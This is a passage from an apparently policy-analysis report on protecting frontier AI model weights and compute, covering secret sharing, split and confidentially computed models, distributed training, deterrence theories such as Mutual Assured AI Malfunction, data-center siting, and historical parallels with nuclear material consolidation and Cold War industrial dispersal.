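|---|---|---|
| One full copy at one site | 2% | 5% |
| Full copies at five sites | 9.6% | 0.00003% |
| Five shares, any two rebuild the weights | 0.38% | 0.003% |
| Five shares, any three rebuild the weights | 0.008% | 0.12% |
| Five shares, any four rebuild the weights | 0.00008% | 2.3% |

With the three-of-five rule, theft is about 250 times less likely than with a single copy, and loss is about 40 times less likely. Unlike spreading full copies, spreading shares reduces both risks.

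Risks shared by all the sites remove most of this benefit. A thief who finds a flaw common to all the sites can collect every share, so if such flaws account for 1.5 percentage points of the 2% risk of theft, the risk falls only to 1.5%. If events that strike all the sites at once account for 1 point of the 5% risk of destruction, the risk of loss falls only to 1.06%. The developer should therefore store the shares under different software, administrators and, if possible, governments. This variety makes full copies easier to steal, but it makes shares harder to steal because the thief needs flaws in three systems.

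Thieves could also collect shares one at a time. Over ten years, the chance that they take at least three of the five is 4.6%. The developer can guard against this by refreshing the shares, which means adding a new random curve that equals zero at x = 0 to the old curve. The secret stays the same, but old shares no longer combine with new ones. Refreshing every year cuts the ten-year risk to 0.08%. Model weights lose much of their value well within ten years, but a developer might keep a master key for that long.

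Splitting the weights into shares held at different sites protects them only until someone uses the model, because the site that rebuilds the weights then has a full copy. Cryptographic methods can compute directly on shares or encrypted data, but *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Hewa Koneputugodage et al., 2026) describes the extra computing and communication as prohibitive at scale.

### Splitting a running model between sites

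A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and each layer passes a list of numbers, called activations, to the next. A developer could put the first fifth of the layers at one site, the next fifth at a second, and so on. Engineers call this pipeline parallelism and mostly use it inside one data center. The last site generates the next token and sends it back to the first, and the process repeats for each token of the answer.

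The links carry activations, never weights. If a model's activations are lists of 16,384 two-byte numbers, each token sends about 33 kilobytes across each boundary. A thousand tokens per second then need about 260 megabits per second, which a data center can easily handle, but a weight enclave capped at 0.5 megabits per second could pass on only about two tokens per second. The draft SL5 standard also forbids direct network links between enclaves.

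Distance between sites slows each answer. If five sites form a ring with 1,000 km between neighbors, the signal takes 25 milliseconds to travel around the ring for each token, so no answer can appear faster than 40 tokens per second, even with infinitely fast chips. A model that reasons for 10,000 tokens before answering would spend more than four minutes on signal travel alone. The sites can work on many answers at once, so the chips can stay busy, but each user waits longer. Long and colleagues cite a speed of 6 tokens per second for Petals, a system that splits a 70-billion-weight model among volunteers' computers. With sites 50 km apart, the travel time falls to just over a millisecond per token. Placing the sites that close together would be a reasonable design against theft, but a single blackout could stop them all.

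To steal the whole model, a thief has to succeed at all five sites. If the chance of success at each site is 2% per year, the chance of stealing the whole model is about one in 300 million per year, though a flaw in shared management software would make it far higher. But the model also stops if any site fails. If each site has a 5% chance of failing in a given year, the model stops in 23% of years. Giving every part a second site, for ten in all, lowers that figure to 1.2% and raises the chance of theft to only about one in ten million.

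A single stolen part cannot answer queries, but it may still be valuable because a thief could train new layers to replace the missing ones. This would presumably be easier with four-fifths of the model than with one-fifth. Long and colleagues studied a thief who gradually collects all the parts by breaking in at different times, but did not test one who trains replacements for missing parts.

The defense repeatedly changes the model's parts. At each boundary between two parts, one side multiplies its last weights by a random matrix (a grid of numbers), and the other multiplies its first weights by the inverse of that matrix. The two changes cancel out, so the model's answers stay the same. Both sides then delete the matrix. Parts stolen at different times have been changed by different matrices, so they don't work together.

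On two models with about half a billion and one billion weights, 10,000 rounds of these changes left quality almost unchanged. Making a change every 30 seconds added about 3% to the running time, 0.1% to the network traffic and 10% to the memory use. When Long and colleagues assembled a model from mismatched layers, it performed about as badly as an untrained one, and repairing it took at least 60% of the computing needed to train from scratch.

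This evidence is promising but weak for a frontier developer. The experiments simulated the whole network on one machine, and saving 40% of the cost of a billion-dollar training run would still be worth $400 million to a thief. A thief who could feed the model the same input on both occasions could also calculate the missing matrix, although Long and colleagues consider this impractical and easy to prevent. Their design is meant for strangers who pool their chips, each of whom controls only a small part of the network. A state that has hacked several campuses could take all the parts at the same moment, so they would fit together.

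*SLIP* (2024) keeps the valuable part of a model's weights on a trusted machine. The rest is supposed to be worthless to a thief, even one who tries to restore the missing part. A developer could then put most of the computing at lightly guarded sites. But the trusted machine would have to take part in every answer, so an outage there would stop all the other sites.

Training a split model over long distances is possible but slower. In *Orion-100B*, Cruz reports a run by the company Macrocosmos, which divided a 100-billion-weight model into 16 parts and trained three copies of each part, using 48 chips in total across five American data centers. Compression cut each batch of activations from 140.6 to 2.2 megabytes. During training, the chips worked at about 65% of the speed they would have reached side by side. The system also spent 18% of its time merging the copies.

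The run stopped after two days and 1.1 billion tokens, too few to show how good a finished model would be. Quality is a concern with this method. *Learned Subspace Compression for Communication-Efficient Pipeline Parallelism* (2026) explains that compression errors can average out when each site trains a full copy, but build up in a split model because each part works on the distorted output of the part before it.

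### Decrypting weights only inside verified chips

Confidential computing lets a site run a whole model while hiding the weights from the people who operate the machines. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how this works on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Combined with encrypted weights, the process has four steps:

1. The server's main processor starts a sealed virtual machine and encrypts its memory with keys that the cloud company's software never has.
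2. The AI chips start in a matching mode, and the hardware encrypts the links between them and the processor.
3. The processor and the AI chips each produce a signed report, called an attestation, of what they are running. The signatures trace back to the manufacturers.
4. The developer's key service, which may be thousands of kilometers away, checks the reports and only then sends the key that decrypts the weights.

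A cloud administrator who copies the disk gets an encrypted file. The developer can also cut off a site it distrusts by refusing to send more keys, though machines already running may keep the weights until they restart.

The key service is a shared weakness, because a break-in could expose the weights at every site and an outage could stop machines everywhere from restarting. *CryptoTensors* (2025), a proposed file format for encrypted weights, assumes a trustworthy key service exists and does not cover how to protect it. Secret sharing can help by letting the developer divide the key among five services and require three of them to approve each release.

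Researchers have broken the hardware protections that these techniques rely on. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes two attacks from 2025, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, in which the attacker fits a small device between a server's memory modules and their slots. Both exploit the way current processors encrypt memory, in which the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted text. In TEE.fail, the attacker observes this text and infers secrets from it. In Battering RAM, the attacker makes several addresses point to the same place in memory and uses the overlap to extract secrets. Fixing the weakness requires new processor hardware, which is feasible because an older Intel design for consumer computers varied the encryption with every write and resisted such attacks.

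According to *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026), TEE.fail also extracted a key that Intel's system uses to certify machines as genuine. A thief with such a key might get an unprotected computer through the check in step 4 and receive the weights. The key could come from a server bought on the open market, so the thief would not need to enter a data center. The developer can block this by sending keys only to machines it has registered itself. The paper adds a software-only attack that extracts a root secret from AMD's EPYC Milan processors.

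Flaws in the main processor matter even when the weights are on an AI chip. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) points out that in Nvidia's system, the sealed virtual machine holds all sensitive code and data before they reach the AI chip and has full control over the chip's configuration.

Thiergart and colleagues note that manufacturers exclude physical attacks from the threats their products are designed to resist. They also warn that current chips cannot stop an attacker from combining several permitted operations to extract data, and suggest restricting a chip to programs that developers have checked in advance for such combinations.

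*TEE Anchor* points out that someone has to install the device by hand, so a well-guarded data center resists these attacks better. But this dependence on physical security makes confidential computing less useful for making dispersal safe than for making renting safe. It works best against remote administrators, whose number hardly grows with the number of sites, and worst against technicians and intruders, who are a danger at every site.

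### Training with rare exchanges

Google DeepMind's DiLoCo method, from 2023, made it practical to train one model at distant sites. Each site starts with the same full copy of the model and trains it independently on its own data for many steps. It then calculates how much its weights have changed. The sites average these changes, apply the average to the shared model and start again from the result. Exchanging changes every 500 steps instead of every step cuts total traffic by a factor of 500.

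Later versions send the model piece by piece while training continues, which avoids a sudden burst of traffic. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) also removed the need for sites to wait for each other. A central program merges changes from whichever sites have sent them, and a site that drops out can catch up later.

*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google used the method to train a model with 12 billion weights across four American regions. The largest model trained this way may be Covenant-72B, which was trained over ordinary internet connections by participants who could join and leave freely (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, *Covenant-72B*, 2026).

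| Run | Weights | Sites | Communication | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | Up to 14 | 8.3 minutes after every 38 minutes of training | Mostly below Llama 2 7B, a smaller model |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | Up to 20 | 70 seconds after every 20 minutes, with changes compressed 146-fold | Close to Llama 2 70B |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, controlled tests (2026) | Up to 9 billion | 8 separate groups of chips | 0.84 instead of 198 gigabits per second, in simulation | 64.1% on average, against 64.4% for standard training |
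| Decoupled DiLoCo, regional run (2026) | 12 billion | 4 | Links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second | No separate score published |

The controlled tests are the best evidence on quality because they compare the two methods on the same model and data. They suggest a loss in quality too small to distinguish from chance, but the models tested were far smaller than frontier models. Covenant-72B scored higher than Llama 2 70B on a test of general knowledge (67.1% to 65.6%) and lower on a test of common sense (80.6% to 84.3%). Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison is not fully controlled, since the models were trained on different data. Llama 2 also dates from 2023, so matching it in 2026 is weak evidence about frontier work.

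Models trained over the internet are still far smaller in scale than centralized ones. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* estimated that the largest used about a thousandth of the computing used for centralized models. The later Covenant-72B took less than twice as much computing as the largest of those, judging by its number of weights and training tokens. A frontier developer with private fiber between its campuses faces fewer obstacles than volunteers do. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* sketches a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites, but predicts that developers will build single sites of several gigawatts first.

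These methods clearly help against breakdowns. Douillard, Rush and colleagues simulated 1.2 million chips, each of which failed about once a year. Standard training that could continue on fewer chips after a failure used 58% of the chips' time productively, compared with 88% for training in eight independent groups. The same eight-group design would let a run continue after a fire at one campus, without restarting from a saved snapshot elsewhere.

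Short link failures also seem tolerable. In *A Link Budget for Learning*, Reddy (2026) simulated training over 1,000 km of fiber and found no clear harm when each site missed 2% of the exchanges. That is about ten times the downtime of the earlier example's link with two fail-closed encryption devices. Reddy also found that about five bits per number were enough, instead of the usual 16. However, rare errors in certain bits ruined a run. An attacker who could alter the traffic might therefore ruin the training, so each site must discard any message that fails an integrity check. These results come from very small models, some with only 22,000 weights.

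### Training traffic and the outbound cap

A full exchange for a 2-terabyte model takes 160 seconds over a link of 100 gigabits per second. If the sites had to do this after every 10-second step, training would run at about a seventeenth of its normal speed. Exchanging once every 500 steps would add only about 3% to training time, and hundredfold compression would shorten each exchange to less than two seconds.

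The same methods send too much data for an outbound cap meant to make theft take a year. Even after hundredfold compression, one exchange over a 0.5-megabit-per-second link takes more than three and a half days. The sites could complete only about 27 exchanges in a 100-day run, using all their outbound capacity. Training Covenant-72B took more than 3,600 exchanges. Daily couriers would allow 100 exchanges over the same 100 days.

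A faster link would weaken the protection in proportion to its speed. If a link has just enough capacity for one exchange an hour, compressed a hundredfold, a thief who controls it can copy the full weights in 100 hours. This is much safer than an ordinary fast link, which would allow the theft in 160 seconds, because security staff have about four days to notice. But four days is far less than a year, and the developer would be relying on detection.

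Low-communication training also does not reduce the number of complete models. Every site in the DiLoCo runs holds a full copy of the newest version, which is the one most worth stealing. If each site has an independent 2% annual risk of theft, training at four sites instead of one raises the annual risk of at least one theft from 2% to 7.8%. Splitting the model across sites avoids keeping a full copy at each one, but it requires sending activations between sites throughout every training step.

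### What developers can disperse safely now

These techniques are most clearly useful for backups. A developer can protect its weights against both theft and destruction by storing secret shares of them at five sites under separate control. The methods are decades old and cost almost nothing compared with the chips. Experiments on small models, and any model that open-weight rivals have already matched, can run almost anywhere without these techniques.

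Current commercial models are harder to protect because users need them in many places. Confidential computing at well-guarded sites is a sensible improvement because it removes much of the danger from hackers and cloud administrators. It would probably not stop a leading intelligence service that recruited a technician, so a developer that uses it should still treat every site as holding a full copy of the model.

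Training across sites that rarely exchange data makes sense when theft of the model matters little, as with Covenant-72B, whose developers published the weights. For its most valuable models, a developer can train at several sites only if it accepts several complete copies of the model and links much faster than the draft SL5 standard allows. Splitting the model across sites could eventually remove the need for complete copies, but the largest test so far lasted two days. Until someone trains a strong model that way, training and running the most valuable models belong at a very small number of heavily protected sites.

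## How siting affects rival states' incentives to attack

The calculations so far have mostly treated the chance of an attack as fixed. But a hostile state chooses whether to attack, and where its rival builds data centers affects that choice. Siting changes how likely an attack is to succeed, what the attacker would spend or lose, and how much the attacker fears leaving the data centers alone.

Suppose a state believes there is a probability w that a rival's AI project will let the rival dominate it, which it counts as a loss of L. An attack would stop the project with probability s and would cost the attacker c, mainly through retaliation. The state gains from attacking if:

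s × w × L > c

The table uses illustrative figures, with L = 100.

| What the rival builds | s | w | c | Loss avoided by attacking | Worth attacking? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One campus near a city | 80% | 20% | 20 | 16 | No |
| One remote campus | 80% | 20% | 10 | 16 | Yes |
| Ten remote campuses | 20% | 20% | 10 | 4 | No |
| One fortified remote campus | 30% | 20% | 10 | 6 | No |
| The same fortress, taken as a bid for dominance | 30% | 60% | 10 | 18 | Yes |

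Fortifying a single campus prevents an attack only if the rival state does not see the fortifications as preparation for domination. Attacking ten campuses would also become worthwhile once the rival put its chance of being dominated above 50%.

Karl Mueller's chapter in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways to avert such attacks. Denial, through hardening, concealment and resilience, lowers s. The threat of punishment raises c, though it works poorly against covert sabotage because the victim may not know whom to punish. Reassurance lowers w. Mueller stresses that stability depends on what leaders believe about AI, even if they are wrong.

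### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) sets out the best-known theory of rival states' incentives to attack. It argues that a state with sole control of superintelligence (AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks) could overpower every other state, and that everyone would be in danger if that state lost control of the AI. Rivals would therefore sabotage the project before it succeeded, and a state that expected this would not try to build superintelligence. The paper calls this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction (MAD).

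A rival's sabotage could escalate from covert operations to open cyberattacks and then to missile strikes on data centers, though Hendrycks and colleagues think missiles are probably unnecessary. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) write in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems develop their successors without human help, would clearly justify disruption. They expect a recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would give rivals time to act.

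MAIM works only while AI projects remain vulnerable, so Hendrycks and colleagues favor understandings between states not to fortify data centers. Hendrycks's post *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* also advises developers to prioritize security against terrorists and insiders (SL3 or SL4) over SL5. Dispersal also weakens MAIM, because an attacker has more to destroy. A commenter defending MAIM beneath Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* conceded this and suggested that states might agree to centralize their compute to stay vulnerable. MAIM thus favors a few large, visible campuses without the heavy defenses of a concentrated strategy.

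Strong protection against theft can also make a rival more afraid. Wildeford and Delaney note that China could stay competitive by stealing a leading American model. If SL5 blocked both theft and hacking, China would have fewer responses left short of missile strikes. Delaney therefore concludes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that people who prefer MAIM to an American race should not want SL5. But a developer cannot leave its weights exposed to only one state, so following this advice would also help every other capable thief.

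### Whether dispersed or rebuilt compute defeats sabotage

RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr replied to the theory in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*. Their main practical objection, which Mazarr repeats in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, is that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney add that the victim could rebuild, move its training to another facility, or distribute it over several.

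An attacker doesn't have to destroy everything, though. Assume that a developer's capacity doubles every seven months, as the largest single site's has, and that construction continues at that pace after an attack. Losing a share f of its capacity then sets the developer back by:

delay in months = 7 × log₂(1 ÷ (1 − f))

Delaney counts sabotage as effective if it delays American AI by at least six months. By this standard, the attacker has to destroy about 45% of the developer's capacity. One successful attack is enough if the developer has a single campus, but the attacker has to disable five if the capacity is split equally among ten. Repeated attacks could extend the delay, as they did after the March 2026 strikes on Amazon's Gulf regions.

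Some forms of sabotage could affect many sites at once, so spreading chips over more campuses would not protect against them. Delaney mentions a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere, whose electromagnetic pulse could damage electronics across much of the United States. An attacker could also tamper with shared parts or software. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that a national project using existing suppliers could install Chinese implants in its own data centers. Delaney notes that China might only need to claim that it had planted malicious code in a training run, since the United States might then distrust its own model.

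Hendrycks and Khoja reply that AI development is vulnerable now. Frontier data centers are too large and hot to bury easily, powerful states could block the supply of AI hardware for months or years, and fixing these weaknesses would slow a developer in the race. Their claim that data centers are physically vulnerable is well supported, since gigawatt campuses are easy to find and hard to shield. But a developer with several large campuses can restart an interrupted training job at another one.

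Rehman and colleagues also doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter anyone, because a state that halts its project loses about as much as a state whose project is sabotaged. Suppose success is worth 100 to the state, halting is worth zero, and sabotage works 80% of the time. If a sabotaged state loses only its project, trying has an expected value of 20. The threat therefore deters the state only if sabotage brings an additional loss of more than 25. If dispersal cuts the success rate of sabotage to 20%, the additional loss has to exceed 400.

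Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful without stopping a determined state. The threat of attack would make such a state spend money on protection and might steer it away from the riskiest methods. This is plausible, but a threat with these effects would only slow a bid for dominance, not prevent it.

Delaney's review gives rough estimates of a 70% chance that China would expect American superintelligence to disempower it, a 60% chance that China would then sabotage American AI effectively, and a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Multiplied together, these give about a 25% chance of all three. The estimates are one researcher's judgments, but if dispersing compute or siting it underground halved the chance of the United States backing down, the combined probability would fall to about 13%.

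### How far the nuclear comparison goes

Under MAD, each country's cities are exposed, but enough of its weapons would survive an attack to strike back, so neither side can gain by striking first. MAIM leaves the AI project exposed, so a state that attacks early can remove the danger it fears. Mazarr argues that this reverses the logic that kept the Cold War stable. He and his RAND colleagues expect "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror" because there is no clear sign of when a project becomes dangerous.

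Hendrycks and colleagues compare an agreement not to fortify data centers to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which limited American and Soviet missile defenses. The comparison is imperfect because the treaty let both countries keep missiles in hardened silos and submarines, which preserved their ability to retaliate. A no-fortification agreement would leave data centers without such protection, although a country that lost its AI project could still attack its rival's with missiles and hackers.

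Hendrycks and Khoja consider many of these comparisons irrelevant, because MAIM relies on preemption and needs neither retaliation nor proof of who carried out an attack. They prefer the example of American action against Iran's nuclear program. That example is closer because it involves stopping a project before it succeeds, but it doesn't show that the threat of attack leads states to leave their projects exposed. Iran built its Fordow enrichment plant inside a mountain, though the United States still bombed it in June 2025. Iran also had no nuclear weapons to respond with. Wildeford and Delaney note that American policy in 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, a possibility China would have to consider before sabotaging an American campus.

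Nuclear weapons may also reduce the fear on which the theory depends. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon argues that even a state with a massive lead in AI could not reliably destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear forces. A rival that believed this would have less reason to attack data centers.

No state is publicly known to have attacked a frontier AI project to slow its progress, so nobody can test either side's predictions directly. Iran did attack commercial data centers, but because of their links to the US military. A government could avoid giving rivals that reason to attack by keeping military work away from the campuses that train frontier models.

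AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* warns that states could miss a rival's breakthrough, or mistake normal work for a threat and attack needlessly. Satellites can show the size of a campus but not what its chips are doing. Dispersal makes both mistakes more likely if it hides which sites matter.

Several writers recommend resilience instead. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI, while the United States conceals, disperses and hardens its infrastructure. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also recommend a more resilient AI industry to deter conflict, drawing on the Cold War. Both camps appeal to nuclear history. They disagree mainly about whether protecting an AI project makes a first strike pointless, as putting missiles in submarines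 does, or urgent, because it resembles preparation for conquest.

### Data centers away from cities

Hendrycks and colleagues also borrow the idea of "city avoidance" from nuclear strategy. If large data centers are in remote places, an attack kills fewer people and is less likely to start a wider war. Delaney adds that the data centers should be separate from critical civilian and military infrastructure. A desert campus that shares a substation with a city might not meet that standard, because an attack on its power supply could black out the city too.

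Many existing data centers are far from meeting this standard. According to Defense.info, Northern Virginia has more than 300, a short drive from the Pentagon and CIA headquarters. Data centers used for training are easier to site remotely than those that serve users.

Remote siting also makes an attack more tempting, as the first two rows of the table showed. If it made an attack three times as likely but cut the deaths from each attack by 99%, expected deaths at the site would still fall by 97%. Total deaths could still rise if an attack led to war, even if it killed no one at the site. It is a reasonable guess that a government would retaliate less for a ruined campus than for dead citizens, but there is no direct evidence of this from data centers.

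Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty to halt the development of superintelligence in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They left out a measure to site data centers away from cities, explaining that data centers are already often near cities and that states could probably shut them down without much collateral damage. They add that a different agreement might treat data centers as military facilities.

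### What a single national project might provoke

Beyond choosing sites, a government might merge its companies' frontier work into one national project. In a research note for Forethought, Hadshar and Davidson expect such a project to be harder to steal from but a more valuable target. If the merger cut each attempt's chance of success from 2% to 1%, but rivals made three attempts a year instead of one, the annual risk of theft would rise from 2% to about 3%. Rivals might also start earlier, before the project had finished building its defenses.

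Stronger security would shut out many criminals and weaker states, whatever their motives, but China has far greater resources and would probably try harder. Hadshar and Davidson therefore think merging American AI projects is more likely to limit how widely dangerous models spread than to keep them from China. They also suggest that a merger could lead China to merge its own projects, or to blockade Taiwan, where most advanced AI chips are made, to slow American work.

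Hendrycks and colleagues expect a similar reaction to an American project in a desert compound, which satellites would reveal and rivals might attack. A game-theory paper by Katzke and Futerman, described in the Washington Examiner's *Mutually assured malfunction and the new AI cold war*, also concludes that a race to superintelligence would raise the risk of war between great powers.

All these predictions come from reasoning about incentives, and they do not distinguish between two possible causes of provocation. If rivals react to a declared national mission, spreading its chips over ten campuses will not calm them. But if they react to a visible concentration of chips, a private company's campus could also provoke them. Vogt and Kollars (2026), in *Data Center Warfare*, expect the largest campuses to become high-value targets either way.

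### Sites that inspectors can watch

Concentration could make an attack less likely if it helped states verify that a rival was keeping an agreement. The draft by Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would ban large training runs and place most AI chips under international monitoring. Its article on chip consolidation contains these rules:

- Within 120 days, each country must move every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100 chips into declared facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.
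- Countries must list the location, type and number of these chips, update the list at least every 90 days, and give 14 days' notice before moving any.
- They may not use so many locations that monitoring becomes infeasible. If the treaty's technical body asks, they must consolidate further.

Large data centers could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a larger facility and use them remotely. Scher and colleagues estimate how easily governments could find clusters of different sizes.

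| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Ease of finding it |
|---|---|
| More than 100,000 | Easy |
| About 10,000 | Probably also fairly easy |
| About 1,000 | Unclear |
| Fewer than 100 | Possibly quite difficult |

The top row fits Epoch AI's success in finding large campuses using public information, but the lower rows are informed guesses. They suggest that inspection depends more on sites being large than on there being few of them. A country with a million chips could put 100,000 at each of ten campuses far from one another, and inspectors could easily find them all. If it divided the same chips among 1,000 buildings, some might escape notice.

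The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities, so monitoring a few hundred AI sites may be feasible. But Scher and colleagues caution that such precedents show only that inspection is practical, not that it would work for AI. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, are more doubtful because civilian and military AI often look the same, and inspectors would need deep access to economic and military secrets to tell them apart. The draft partly avoids this problem by limiting training for every purpose, but inspectors would still have to distinguish training from the permitted use of existing models.

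The list of sites used for inspection would also give rivals a list of targets. Scher and colleagues partly intend this, because they want consolidated chips to be easy to disable if a country breaks the agreement. Inspectors would initially need continuing physical access to the chips, which could expose model weights. The draft agreement allows more automated monitoring and fewer foreign visits at sensitive sites, but Scher and colleagues accept that some information may leak.

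The need to consolidate might be temporary. Scher and colleagues call consolidation the only feasible option at present, short of destroying the chips, but they expect that secure monitoring features built into chips could take two to five years to develop. Manufacturers would then need time to produce new chips or retrofit old ones. After that, inspectors might be able to check dispersed chips without making their owners move them.

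## Earlier choices between consolidation and dispersal

Governments have faced this choice before. The United States gathered weapons-usable nuclear material at fewer sites to prevent theft. Decades earlier, it had tried to spread out its factories so that atomic bombs would destroy fewer of them. Ukraine and Estonia stored copies of state records in other countries. Model weights resemble nuclear material in some ways and state records in others, and AI chips have a lot in common with factories, but none of these cases matches AI closely.

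### Nuclear material at fewer sites

In 2007, the US Department of Energy kept weapons-usable nuclear material at ten sites in eight states. *Securing U.S. Nuclear Material* (2007), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, explains that terrorists could steal plutonium or highly enriched uranium to make a bomb, or break in and scatter it on the spot. The most sensitive sites therefore had alarms, fences, vaults and guards with automatic weapons.

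The department sets a site's level of protection using a classified description of the attackers the site must be able to stop. RAND's security levels for weights work in a similar way. The department revised its description several times after September 11, 2001, and the revisions greatly raised the cost of guarding the material. It expected Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California to spend $464 million on security and storage between fiscal years 2007 and 2014. It estimated that plutonium at the Hanford site in Washington State would cost $831 million through 2018, including security upgrades. By comparison, secure transport of surplus plutonium from Hanford, Livermore and Los Alamos to the Savannah River Site in South Carolina would cost about $116 million.

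The department planned to keep the most dangerous quantities of nuclear material at only five sites, but after nearly two years its planning committee had drafted just two of eight plans. The committee had three chairs in 2005, and nobody was sure who could approve its work. The central inventory was 6 to 18 months out of date, so the committee had to ask each site what it held. The law also barred plutonium shipments to Savannah River until the department gave Congress a plan for disposing of the plutonium, which it did not do until September 2007.

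Livermore was an obvious site to clear of nuclear material because, as the watchdog group POGO pointed out, about seven million people lived within 50 miles of it. The National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Department of Energy that runs the weapons laboratories, moved the deadline for removing the material from 2014 to 2012. NNSA (2008) said the country had too much of this material at too many sites.

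The laboratory had to move about 1,700 items (Riley, *Overview of the De-Inventory Effort at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory*, 2013). Staff had to stabilize almost every item before shipping it, and each receiving site had its own packaging rules. The work took five years. The material needed protection in the meantime, and GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2009) reports that an April 2008 inspection found significant weaknesses in Livermore's guard force.

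Guards also had little reason to stay at a site that would soon need fewer of them. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the De-Inventory of Special Nuclear Material* (2012) estimates that Livermore paid $15.2 million in bonuses to keep them until the end, enough to give about 300 people $50,000 each. The bonuses equaled about six months of the $30 million in annual savings that the Inspector General expected. ExchangeMonitor's *Livermore Completes De-Inventorying Effort* (2014) puts the expected savings at about $40 million a year.

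The administration announced on September 21, 2012, that the removal was complete. Sandia, another weapons laboratory, had been cleared in 2008, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Special nuclear material removed from Livermore* (2012). A 2006 law had set the goal of removing such material from all the national security laboratories by March 2012, but Los Alamos kept its role and took in some of Livermore's material.

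The costs work similarly for AI, since guards, alarms and vetted staff are expensive at every site, and preparing for a stronger attacker raises the cost at all of them. Livermore also stayed useful after the removal. It keeps small quantities in six areas, and a committee checks transfers so that the site's total stays below the amount that requires the strictest protection. Its staff do the remaining work at Los Alamos, Nevada and Idaho. An AI developer could similarly keep only small models at most of its sites, and engineers there could use the frontier model remotely.

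The comparison is weaker for theft. If someone steals plutonium, staff can eventually discover the loss by counting and weighing what remains, but a thief who copies model weights leaves the originals in place. Removing the weights from a site therefore prevents future thefts there but doesn't show whether anyone has already copied them. Deleting the files takes minutes instead of five years, but an engineer can undo the consolidation just as quickly by making an unrecorded copy.

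Plutonium also stays usable in weapons for thousands of years, so consolidating it continues to save money on guarding. Model weights lose their value within months, so a developer has to consolidate each new model but can stop protecting old ones.

### Factories and the atomic bomb

In August 1951, President Truman ordered federal agencies to steer new factories away from likely bombing targets. In his *Statement of Policy on Industrial Dispersion* (Truman, 1951), he cited the Soviet atomic test, the probability that bombers could get through any defenses, and the war in Asia. American companies were spending about $18 billion a year on new plants and equipment, largely in already highly industrialized areas.

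The policy left existing factories where they were. Truman accepted that they were efficient partly because they were close together, and did not want to damage them, "lest the remedy become worse than the ill". New and expanding plants were to go at least 10 to 20 miles from industrial centers and other key plants, as TIME reported that month. The government offered four main inducements:

- tax certificates that let a company deduct the cost of a plant from its income faster than usual
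- allocations of scarce building materials
- emergency loans for defense production
- preference in defense contracts.

Agencies also had to consider dispersal when choosing sites for the government's own facilities.

The government granted $30.5 billion of fast tax write-offs in five and a half years, according to TIME, but the benefit may not have been enough to change a company's choice of site. For example, at a 50% tax rate and 5% interest, deducting the cost of a $10 million plant over five years instead of 20 would be worth about $1.2 million, or 12% of the plant's cost. A company that expected to lose more than that by moving away from its suppliers and skilled workers would do better to stay. The main purpose of the write-offs was to expand defense production. Refusing them to every badly placed plant would have worked against that purpose, and Truman's order applied only "to the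 greatest extent practicable".

Political opposition also weakened the policy. A month earlier, members of Congress from the industrial Northeast and Great Lakes had defeated a proposal to force new defense plants into less populated areas. Senator Theodore Francis Green of Rhode Island argued that compact industrial areas were easier to defend than scattered plants. Similarly, interceptors pooled at one AI campus can protect it better than the same number could protect ten.

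It is hard to say how many companies complied, because industry was already spreading out. The American Planning Association's *Impact of Large Industries on Small Communities* said in October 1951 that this trend had been under way for some time. History News Network's *Three Cheers for the Suburbs at a Time of Terror* says that new defense plants often went to less crowded areas, but an effort to disperse federal buildings failed. The distance rule let a company build in the outer suburbs of the same city, which it might have preferred anyway. The policy therefore seems to have worked mainly where it matched what companies already wanted.

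By 1960, the government had almost given up on dispersing industry. Ptak (2015) quotes a House hearing from March of that year that found "no active program of dispersion". Leo Hoegh, the head of civil defense, pointed to new industry in Iowa as evidence of progress. Congressman Chet Holifield answered that this was only growth, since none of the old industrial centers had shrunk.

Better weapons had also made the distance rule obsolete. The hydrogen bomb the United States tested in March 1954 was about 1,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. A blast's reach grows with the cube root of its power, so the new bomb could wreck buildings roughly ten miles away instead of one. Late that year, the Atomic Energy Commission called the dispersal policy inadequate. The spacing of Amazon's Gulf data centers likewise proved too small to protect them from an air campaign.

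Like those factories, AI chips work best close together, take a long time to replace, and are sited more for power and cost than for national defense. A government that wants AI companies to disperse would probably need to offer something scarcer than a tax break, such as a faster grid connection.

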